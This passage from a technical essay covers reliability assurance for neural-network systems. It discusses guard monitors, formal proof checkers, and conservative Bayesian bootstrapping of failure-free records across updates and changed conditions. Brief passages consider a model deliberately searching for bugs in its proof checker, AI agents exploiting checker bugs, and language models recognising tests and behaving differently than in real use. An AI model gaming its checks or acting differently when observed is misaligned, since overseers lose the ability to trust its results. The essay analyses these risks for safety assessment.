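Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft, flown by a neural network, that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace called a geofence. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft gets too close to the boundary.

Engineers can calculate how close is "too close". At 30 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, an aircraft turning away in still air travels about 92 metres further towards the boundary. Allowing one second for the override to take effect adds 30 metres, and a possible position error of 10 metres brings the margin to about 130 metres. None of these figures depends on how the network works, so they remain valid after retraining if the aircraft's speed limit stays the same.

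The guard is sufficient only if the aircraft can do no serious harm inside the fence. The guard should also share as little equipment as possible with the network, because a faulty satellite receiver could give both the wrong position. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a road shared with other traffic.

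Aviation already accepts a similar division of labour. Guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite allow a level C main system with a level A monitor to perform a level A function. The draft learning-assurance standard goes no higher than level C, so such a pairing could eventually allow networks in more critical functions.

### A car on a public road

A guard that checks a car's braking distances needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the network, a pedestrian the network fails to detect will also be missing from the guard's calculation, so the guard could fail to protect that pedestrian even if its code were perfect.

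The guard could instead have its own simple sensor, such as the radar in some automatic emergency brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for such a brake within narrow conditions, such as preventing forward collisions on highways at under 80 miles an hour. But forward collisions are only some of the hazards. They cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which current emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Braking also does not stop a robotaxi from getting in the way of a fire engine.

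False alarms are harder to tolerate in a car than on most reactors' test benches because they happen in traffic. If a radar guard brakes hard for an empty cardboard box, the car behind may not stop in time. A guard that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million per check would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can make the guard less sensitive, but then it may act too late. Uber's one-second braking delay was a compromise between these two risks.

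The guard can also force the main system to choose a worse manoeuvre when a better, safe one would trigger the emergency brake. A learned guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, for example by slowing slightly or changing lanes, but its perception would also need assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the counterargument that a guard does not need to account for every kind of accident, because in the last second there is little to do except brake or swerve. A set of simple guards, each for one situation, might then be enough. The system would still have to select the right guard, probably using machine learning. Engineers would also have to show that braking or swerving was the right response each time, which nobody has done for a car in mixed traffic.

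### Monitoring the wrong property

A guard can work exactly as specified and still make matters worse. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 incident in which the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 lost their main instrument displays while trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had reset the equipment because it was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

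In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect the low level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

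They conclude that $p_{nf}$ is the wrong measure of how well a monitored property represents the real danger, because the match may be good on one demand and poor on another. One can add this to their formula. Let $m$ be the share of the network's dangerous failures that a guard working as specified would not prevent. Ignoring shared faults, the pair's pfd is then at most

$$\text{pfd}_A\times\left(m+1-p_{nf,B}\right).$$

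With $m=0.2$ and the earlier values, this is $2.1\times10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. A perfect guard program would reduce it only to $2\times10^{-4}$. The lifetime guarantee also disappears, because a network that keeps failing will eventually fail in a way the guard does not cover.

### When further training makes the guard less useful

The value of $m$ depends on the network, since different networks make different mistakes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured how much $m$ can change. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at successive stages of training. The guard stayed the same throughout and used conventional processing of lidar data to detect obstacles and brake.

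They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the guard, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same journeys and let the guard brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The share of crashes it prevented is its coverage, which corresponds to $1-m$ if the guard's own code has no faults. The table compares the two safest versions:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without guard | Coverage | Crashes per km with guard |
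|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 when neither had the guard, but 18 per cent more often when both did. It had apparently learned to avoid many of the situations the guard could handle, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the guard could not prevent. An assessor who assumed that the guard's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5 across all traffic conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

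The guard raised false alarms on about 0.4 to 1 per cent of simulation steps, at ten steps a second. Some of these may have been useful early warnings, because Terrosi and colleagues counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false. Their method also prevented false alarms from causing crashes, so the guard could only help, whereas a real guard could cause a crash by braking unnecessarily.

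The simulated car was very immature, since even version 5 crashed every two to three kilometres without the guard. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars, and they present the result as proof that the effect can occur. Because it can, developers cannot assume that the guard's coverage, measured once, will still hold after each update to the network. Bishop and colleagues likewise say that a monitor's effectiveness cannot be estimated separately from the particular vehicle. The geofence avoids the problem because it is designed to stop the aircraft at the boundary whatever the network commands.

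### A second network as the guard

Where conventional guards are too crude, developers can add a second network with different sensors, design and training data. If each network failed to detect a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and the failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic, because some situations are hard for any perception system. In San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged them several yards. Two teams working separately could both have left such an event out of their training data. Directly confirming a joint failure rate of one in 100 million would take about 300 million encounters without a joint failure.

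Engineers can test the more modest claim that the second network rarely fails when the main one does. If the second network handles all of 300 representative demands on which the main network failed, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 per cent of such demands. This does not show that either network is fault-free, and they would need to repeat the test after retraining either one.

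A learned guard can also reduce how often a conventional one has to act. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system as the last resort. In a car, a second network could change lanes to avoid the cardboard box before the emergency brake reacted. If the second network proved less independent than expected, the car would make more emergency stops, but the safety claim would still depend on the brake. This works only for hazards that the brake covers.

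### Outputs that a small program can check

A guard does not need to perceive the world if everything that matters is in the network's output. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. A formal proof like this, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

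The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two tools confirmed that the exported theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

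None of this requires Claude to be free of faults. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the model is A, the checker is B, and a failure means accepting a false proof. Even if nearly every proof the model wrote were wrong, the probability of accepting a false one would be at most $1-p_{nf}$ for the checker. This bound is calculated as if a faulty checker accepted every false proof, so it would still hold if the model deliberately searched for a bug in the checker. A low failure rate on ordinary proofs would give much less protection against such a search.

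*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, and in other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. He responded by writing a checker, con-leche, that has its own formal proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, it is one of two checkers proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Both accepted the Riemann proof.

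People still have to read the statement being proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the release's statements clause by clause. In two of the companion theorems, a strict inequality excludes exceptions, so replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would make a true statement false. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but many new results come with statements that few people have read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that, for many AI-written proofs, nobody has yet systematically checked that the code proves what the accompanying paper claims.

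The same approach works for other tasks if acceptable outputs have an exact definition, a simple program can recognise them, rejecting an output is safe, and there is time to run the check. One of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes on the Riemann proof, which is acceptable in mathematics but too slow for a moving car.

| Task | What a program can check | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
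| Proving a theorem | Every logical step | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Splitting a number into two factors | That the factors multiply to give the number | Almost nothing |
| Writing software to a formal specification | A proof supplied with the software | The specification, compiler and hardware |
| Planning a railway timetable | That no two trains occupy the same section of track at once | Whether the rules cover every danger |
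| Recommending a drug dose | That the dose is within fixed limits | Whether the drug is right for the patient |
| Detecting pedestrians | Only the format of the answer | Whether anyone is in the road |

For software, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest sending any counterexample the verifier finds back to the model so that it can try again. Failed attempts do no harm if nobody runs the code until it passes. A program can only partly check a drug recommendation. It can reject a dose that would be fatal for any adult, but it cannot detect a patient's allergy to the drug unless someone has recorded it.

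## Changes to the bootstrapping model for learned systems

Where no guard or output checker covers the danger, the assessor has to make a claim about the network itself. Confidence bootstrapping in its original form starts from the probability that the network's pfd is exactly zero, which is usually negligible for a broad task. It also assumes a record without failures, independent demands, and a system and operational profile that stay the same. Researchers have proposed replacements for all of these assumptions, though some of the replacements support much weaker claims.

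### A pfd that is small but not zero

Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a self-driving car sold to the public has a pfd of zero. They suggest claiming only *effective fault-freeness*, which means that, with probability $P_S$, the pfd is at most some very small number $q_S$. Strigini and Povyakalo outlined this idea in 2013 as "quasi-fault-freeness".

The worst case again puts the probability at two points. All of $P_S$ sits at exactly $q_S$, because the assessor has given no reason to think the pfd is any lower. The remaining $1-P_S$ sits at a single higher pfd, $q_N$. After $T_{past}$ demands without failure, the chance that the next $T_{fut}$ will also pass is

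$$R=\frac{P_S(1-q_S)^{T_{past}+T_{fut}}+(1-P_S)(1-q_N)^{T_{past}+T_{fut}}}{P_S(1-q_S)^{T_{past}}+(1-P_S)(1-q_N)^{T_{past}}}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by $(1-q_S)^{T_{past}}$, and writing $r$ for $(1-q_N)/(1-q_S)$, gives

$$R=(1-q_S)^{T_{fut}}\times\frac{P_S+(1-P_S)\,r^{\,T_{past}+T_{fut}}}{P_S+(1-P_S)\,r^{\,T_{past}}}.$$

The fraction is the original formula with $P_S$ in place of $p_{nf}$, so its minimum is the same as before. The new worst-case prediction is therefore the old one multiplied by $(1-q_S)^{T_{fut}}$. Since the fraction is never more than one, no clean record can give confidence higher than this multiplier.

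The table shows the effect for $q_S=10^{-6}$, when the record is as long as the period it has to predict:

| Demands ahead | Cap | Original model, $p_{nf}=0.9$ | New model, $P_S=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| 1 million | 0.368 | 0.974 | 0.358 |

Over short periods the difference hardly matters. Bishop and colleagues imagine a developer who is 80 per cent confident that a car causes at most one accident in $10^8$ kilometres, and who wants 90 per cent confidence that road tests will be free of accidents. If the cap is ignored, each accident-free vehicle-month supports three more. One car drives for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. The fleet then has a record of 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the neglected risk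 stays below 1 per cent for the first 100 vehicle-months.

Justifying the 80 per cent is the hard part. By the conventional calculation, it would take about 160 million accident-free kilometres if driving were the only evidence, so the developer has to rely on simulation, closed-circuit tests and verification.

In the original bootstrapping model, the confidence horizon keeps growing as the clean record gets longer. With the cap, the horizon for 95 per cent confidence can never exceed about $0.051/q_S$ demands, which is 51,000 for a $q_S$ of $10^{-6}$. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would get through that many in 51 days, and one that makes 10,000 a day would do so in about five. An operator who keeps adding vehicles therefore sees the capped horizon shrink in calendar time, even if none of them ever fails.

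### Why clean operation cannot lift the cap

Bishop and colleagues use a $q_S$ of $10^{-3}$ to illustrate the problem. Even after a billion demands without a failure, the calculation would treat the pfd as no better than one in a thousand. A system with that pfd would have less than one chance in $10^{434}$ of completing even the first million demands without a failure. They call such a prediction neither useful nor credible.

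It arises because Bayes' rule can only move probability between values that the prior already includes. A clean record moves probability from $q_N$ to $q_S$ but no lower, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to values below $q_S$. The common-sense objection that the pfd must be far lower amounts to an extra belief about the prior, which the assessor has not yet stated or justified.

Stating a second belief can make a large difference. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the pfd is at most $10^{-6}$, and can also defend a 50 per cent probability that it is at most $10^{-8}$. After ten million demands without failure, the worst-case chance that the next million will pass is about 0.97, compared with 0.37 without the second belief. The new cap on this chance, set by $10^{-8}$, is 0.99 for a million future demands and would begin to matter at around ten million.

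Any non-zero probability that the pfd is exactly zero would remove the cap. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* gives a limiting formula in which confidence approaches one as the clean record grows, because only a fault-free system remains a plausible explanation of the record however long it gets. Replacing the belief about $10^{-8}$ with a 10 per cent probability of a zero pfd raises the figure of 0.37 to about 0.91. However, an assessor should not add that 10 per cent just to get a better answer, because a $p_{nf}$ of 0.1 is a strong claim for a network that has to detect every pedestrian.

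Bishop and colleagues propose to get the further evidence from work that continues while the system operates, such as much more extensive simulated driving and proofs of particular safety properties. This evidence could raise $P_S$ and lower $q_S$, though they leave open how far it would do so in practice. It also has to be separate from the operating record, since counting the same clean miles in both the prior and the record would exaggerate their value.

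### After a failure

Effective fault-freeness does not, on its own, survive an occasional failure, even though it allows a pfd above zero. The assessor has said only that the pfd is at most $q_S$ with probability $P_S$, so the pfd could still be exactly zero. After a failure, the worst case places the whole of $P_S$ at zero. Systems with a pfd of zero cannot fail, so only the unspecified bad systems are left.

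*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* shows that the assessor needs beliefs about at least three ranges of pfd to avoid this. A failure still rules out the lowest range. The claim then depends on the middle range, which covers systems that are imperfect but very reliable. If the upper end of that range is $q_2$, further successes can restore confidence that the next $T_{fut}$ demands will succeed, but only up to $(1-q_2)^{T_{fut}}$.

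The cost of recovery is high. The next table extends the earlier comparison between a flat prior and the worst case over three ranges to records that contain failures. It gives the total number of demands needed for 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will succeed, with the middle range starting at $10^{-6}$:

| Failures seen | Flat prior | Middle range ends at $10^{-4}$ | Middle range ends at $10^{-5}$ |
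|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 | 158,562 |

Under the worst-case calculation, each failure after the first requires roughly 24,000 more demands to restore 99 per cent confidence. If the middle range extended above about 1 in 4,600, no number of successes after a failure would restore it.

Developers usually repair a fault after it causes a failure. They can then restart the count of successes from zero, or keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright, which found the second approach more conservative. It seems the right default for learned systems. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may leave its pfd fluctuating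 with no clear downward trend, and Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software repair.

The kind of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts 90 per cent sure that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions. While there are no failures, separating the two types makes no difference. If the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor whose log records only that a failure occurred would calculate that roughly ten billion more correct decisions restore the lost confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and can argue that neither type is practically impossible, needs about ten trillion.

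If the assessor cannot give a minimum probability for each type of failure, no number of successes is enough. It might then be that a very reliable monitor never intervenes needlessly, in which case a single needless intervention shows that this monitor is not very reliable. If the log is incomplete, a cautious assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible mixture of failure types and use the lowest result. With two unlabelled failures, there are three mixtures.

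### Demands that resemble one another

Successes can also come in clusters, for instance when a test contains only easy demands or its judge overlooks a whole class of failures. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor allows a small probability of such clustering instead of assuming independence, more failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence.

The effect appears in a simplified version of their calculation. Before testing, the assessor has probability $\theta$ that the pfd is at most a target $\varepsilon$, and wants confidence that it is below a looser bound $b$. The assessor also allows a small probability $\delta$ that the outcomes are perfectly clustered, so that every result repeats the first. After $n$ clean tests, the worst-case confidence in the bound is

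$$c(n)=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+\delta(1-b)+(1-\theta-\delta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The middle term in the denominator represents a system with a pfd of $b$ and perfectly clustered outcomes. Its chance of passing the whole test is $1-b$, however long the test is. A good system's chance of passing falls slightly with each additional test case, because its pfd is above zero, so the clustered system eventually becomes the better explanation for a pass.

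In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is 75 per cent sure that the pfd is at most $10^{-5}$ and wants to show that it is below $10^{-4}$. Adding a 1 per cent probability of perfect clustering gives these results:

| Clean tests | Independence certain | 1% doubt about independence | 1% doubt, and the 75% is for a pfd of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
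| 10,000 | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 50,000 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.987 |
| 500,000 | 1.000 | 0.336 | 0.987 |
| 1 million | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.987 |

The last column shows why confidence does not fall when the system may be perfect. A fault-free system passes every test with certainty, so its term never shrinks. Confidence rises towards $\theta/(\theta+(1-b)\delta)$, and more testing cannot raise it above that limit because perfect software and perfectly clustered results would both produce an unbroken run of passes.

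A learned system that is only effectively fault-free has no such protection, and even tiny doubts about independence matter. After 100,000 tests without failure, again with a target of $10^{-5}$, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below $4.7\times10^{-5}$. An assessor with 0.35 per cent doubt can be 99 per cent confident only that it is below 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times weaker.

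*Demonstrating Software Reliability* finds that a few failures can help build confidence. If outcomes were perfectly clustered, a test could contain only successes or only failures, so one isolated failure among many successes rules out perfect clustering. Confidence can then approach one, but only after a great many further successes. But if the assessor's initial doubt about clustering is at least as large as the confidence in the target, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence permanently at zero.

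Salako and Zhao make the assessor responsible for ruling out explanations other than reliability for a run without failures. For a network, the assessor could insert wrong answers into the results to see whether the judge notices them, and compare the test images with a random sample from service. Both checks reduce $\delta$, whereas a larger test of the same kind would not.

### New versions of the system

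Operating records would be much more valuable if they still counted as evidence after an update. Regulators already accept arguments that compare a new system with an old one. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and US rules allow simplified approval of a new medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined how strong a reliability claim such arguments can support.

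They found that even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better can be too optimistic by using the old system's distribution of possible pfds as the prior for the new one. Suppose the old system's pfd was equally likely to be $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-5}$. With this prior, the new system's expected pfd after 1,000 clean tests is about $10^{-5}$, since a system with a pfd of $10^{-2}$ would almost certainly have failed. But perhaps the update improved a bad system from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$, which makes its faults harder to detect by testing. Such a system would pass all 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, and the expected pfd is then about $2.8\times10^{-4}$, some 27 times higher.

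Uncertainty about the improvement makes the worst-case expected pfd much higher. If the old pfd is known to be $p_A$ and the assessor has confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse, the worst-case expected pfd is $1-(1-p_A)c$. With $p_A=10^{-4}$ and $c=0.99$, that is about 1 in 100, because the worst case assigns the remaining 1 per cent probability to a system that fails every time.

If the assessor states only an overall probability that the new version is an improvement, a good record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives an example in which confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls. This happens because the assessor's statement allows for the possibility that only updates to excellent systems are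 harmful. In that case, a longer record without failure makes it more likely that the old system was excellent, and therefore that the update was harmful.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this by requiring *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must have probability $\phi$ that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's pfd was. As the old record grows, the worst-case confidence that the new pfd is below a bound $b$ then approaches

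$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}+(1-\phi)(1-b)^{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of clean demands on the new version and $\varepsilon$ is again a stricter target that both versions probably meet. With no new operation, this is simply $\phi$. The old record can never make the assessor more confident in the new version than in the update itself. If $\phi$ is 0.95, $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and $b$ is $10^{-4}$, then 10,000 clean demands on the new version raise the figure to 0.98.

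The condition is more likely to hold for some changes than for others. Adding an independent monitor that can stop a vehicle means the vehicle will fail only on demands it already failed on. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that such additions rarely reduce safety. Retraining offers no comparable guarantee, because it can cause failures on demands that the old version handled well.

Developers would need direct evidence about what changed in a retrained network before they could count the old version's operation in its favour. They could run the new version on images recorded while the old one was in service. If 100,000 randomly chosen images produced no new failures, they could be 95 per cent confident that the update had broken no more than about 3 in 100,000 cases. This works for a network that labels images, provided the developers kept those images out of the retraining, but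 it works less well for one that steers, because a different steering command would have led to different images.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, extended the original fault-freeness model to cover updates. They found that the old version's record can add substantially to confidence in the new version while the new one has little operating experience. How much it adds depends on how strongly analysis shows the change to be harmless. If the old version had worst-case confidence $R$ of completing some period without failure, and the improvement is unconditional, the new version has at least $\phi R$. With $R=0.94$ and $\phi=0.99$, that is 0.93. After 52 weekly updates, with no allowance for new experience, only $0.99^{52}$, or 59 per cent, of the original confidence would remain.

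### Changed conditions

The same system can also move to a new operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged self-driving car that has driven through the winter and now has to drive in summer. Their assessor is 80 per cent sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent sure that it does no worse in summer than in winter. The assessor wants to be confident that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

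After 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence is 0.844 without any winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those 1,000 raise confidence as much as about 120 extra summer scenarios would, a ratio of roughly eight to one. The benefit then levels off, because a longer winter record cannot show whether summer really is easier.

The 90 per cent needs more support than the example gives it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on adverse conditions making up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. But a network may fail in conditions that people do not find difficult. A car that copes well with rain could be blinded by low sun on a dry road. Justifying the figure would require rates of failure, or at least of near misses, for each kind of condition. The move from summer to winter would be harder still to justify. The paper leaves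 updates to the system itself for future work.

The results in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* hold only between significant updates or changes of environment. To reuse a record, an assessor has to know which demands can be grouped together, so the paper recommends logging the software version and the conditions with every decision. A log might show, for example, how version 5.2 performed in dry daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. A company that keeps only total miles and total crashes cannot separate the relevant part of its record afterwards.

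### Attackers, recognised tests and open-ended tasks

None of these extensions covers demands chosen by an attacker, models that behave differently in tests than in real use, or tasks without a natural end. Readers have to infer the consequences of these cases from the formulas.

An attacker who can run a copy of a network can search for a failing demand instead of waiting for one to occur at random. The input they find may then cause a failure every time it is used. Effective fault-freeness therefore gives almost no protection against attackers, and failure-free operation before they took an interest gives little more. A true $p_{nf}$ still holds if the claim covers the inputs that attackers can supply, because a fault-free system has no failing demand for them to find.

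When a language model recognises some of its test demands as tests, the discount that weakens the pfd bound also applies to $T_{past}$. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, the horizon in the original calculation falls to a tenth. Operation in real use avoids this discount but gives no information about situations that have not yet arisen, such as the first time someone gives an AI agent access to a company's bank account.

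For an agent that works on open-ended tasks, it is unclear what to count as a demand. Suppose each step has one chance in 100,000 of causing a serious failure. A ten-step task then fails about one time in 10,000, but a thousand-step task fails about one time in 100. A record of 10,000 clean ten-step tasks contains only as many steps as 100 thousand-step tasks. Counting steps instead of tasks would help, but steps are far from independent, because an early mistake can spoil many later ones. People also tend to hand over longer and riskier tasks as an agent proves itself, so a clean record leads to a different operational profile from the one under which it was collected.

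### Three systems compared

In this example, three systems have each completed 100,000 demands without a relevant failure, and an operator wants 95 per cent confidence for the next period. The first is a conventional guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a geofence, with a $p_{nf}$ of 0.99. The second is a small neural controller for a mine truck. The claim is that it never lets the truck come closer to the vehicle ahead than a proven formula allows, and its $p_{nf}$ is 0.92 after allowing for doubts about the specification, the verifier and the deployment. The third is a large general model that answers questions from the public. The claim is that it never gives advice that a panel of doctors would judge likely to kill someone, and the assessor gives a 50 per cent probability to a pfd of at most $10^{-5}$. All these inputs are illustrative.

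| System | Starting belief | Horizon after 100,000 clean demands | Longest horizon any clean record could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional guard | $p_{nf}=0.99$ | No limit | No limit |
| Small verified controller | $p_{nf}=0.92$ | About 570,000 demands | Grows with the record |
| Large general model | $P_S=0.5$, $q_S=10^{-5}$ | About 4,000 demands | About 5,100 demands |

The guard needs no record to reach 95 per cent, because its $p_{nf}$ is already higher. If the assessor set its $p_{nf}$ at only 0.9, the most that the best general record of flight software supports, its horizon would be about 310,000 demands. At a mine whose trucks make 1,000 trips a day, the controller would reach its horizon in about 19 months. A general model that answers a million questions a day would reach its horizon in about six minutes.

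After a failure, engineers would withdraw the guard or the controller and look for the cause. The general model's operator might instead accept an occasional failure, but the claim would then rest on the next range of pfds. If the assessor had earlier justified a belief that the pfd might lie between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, the horizon could never again exceed about 510 questions without another kind of evidence.

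For the general model, lowering $q_S$ extends the horizon more than raising $P_S$ does. Raising $P_S$ from 0.5 to 0.9 extends it from 4,000 questions to about 4,900, while keeping $P_S$ at 0.5 and lowering $q_S$ to $10^{-6}$ extends it to about 14,000. By the conventional calculation, an assessor relying on testing alone would need almost 700,000 questions without a failure to support that lower $q_S$ with even 50 per cent confidence, and could not count those questions again as part of the operating record.
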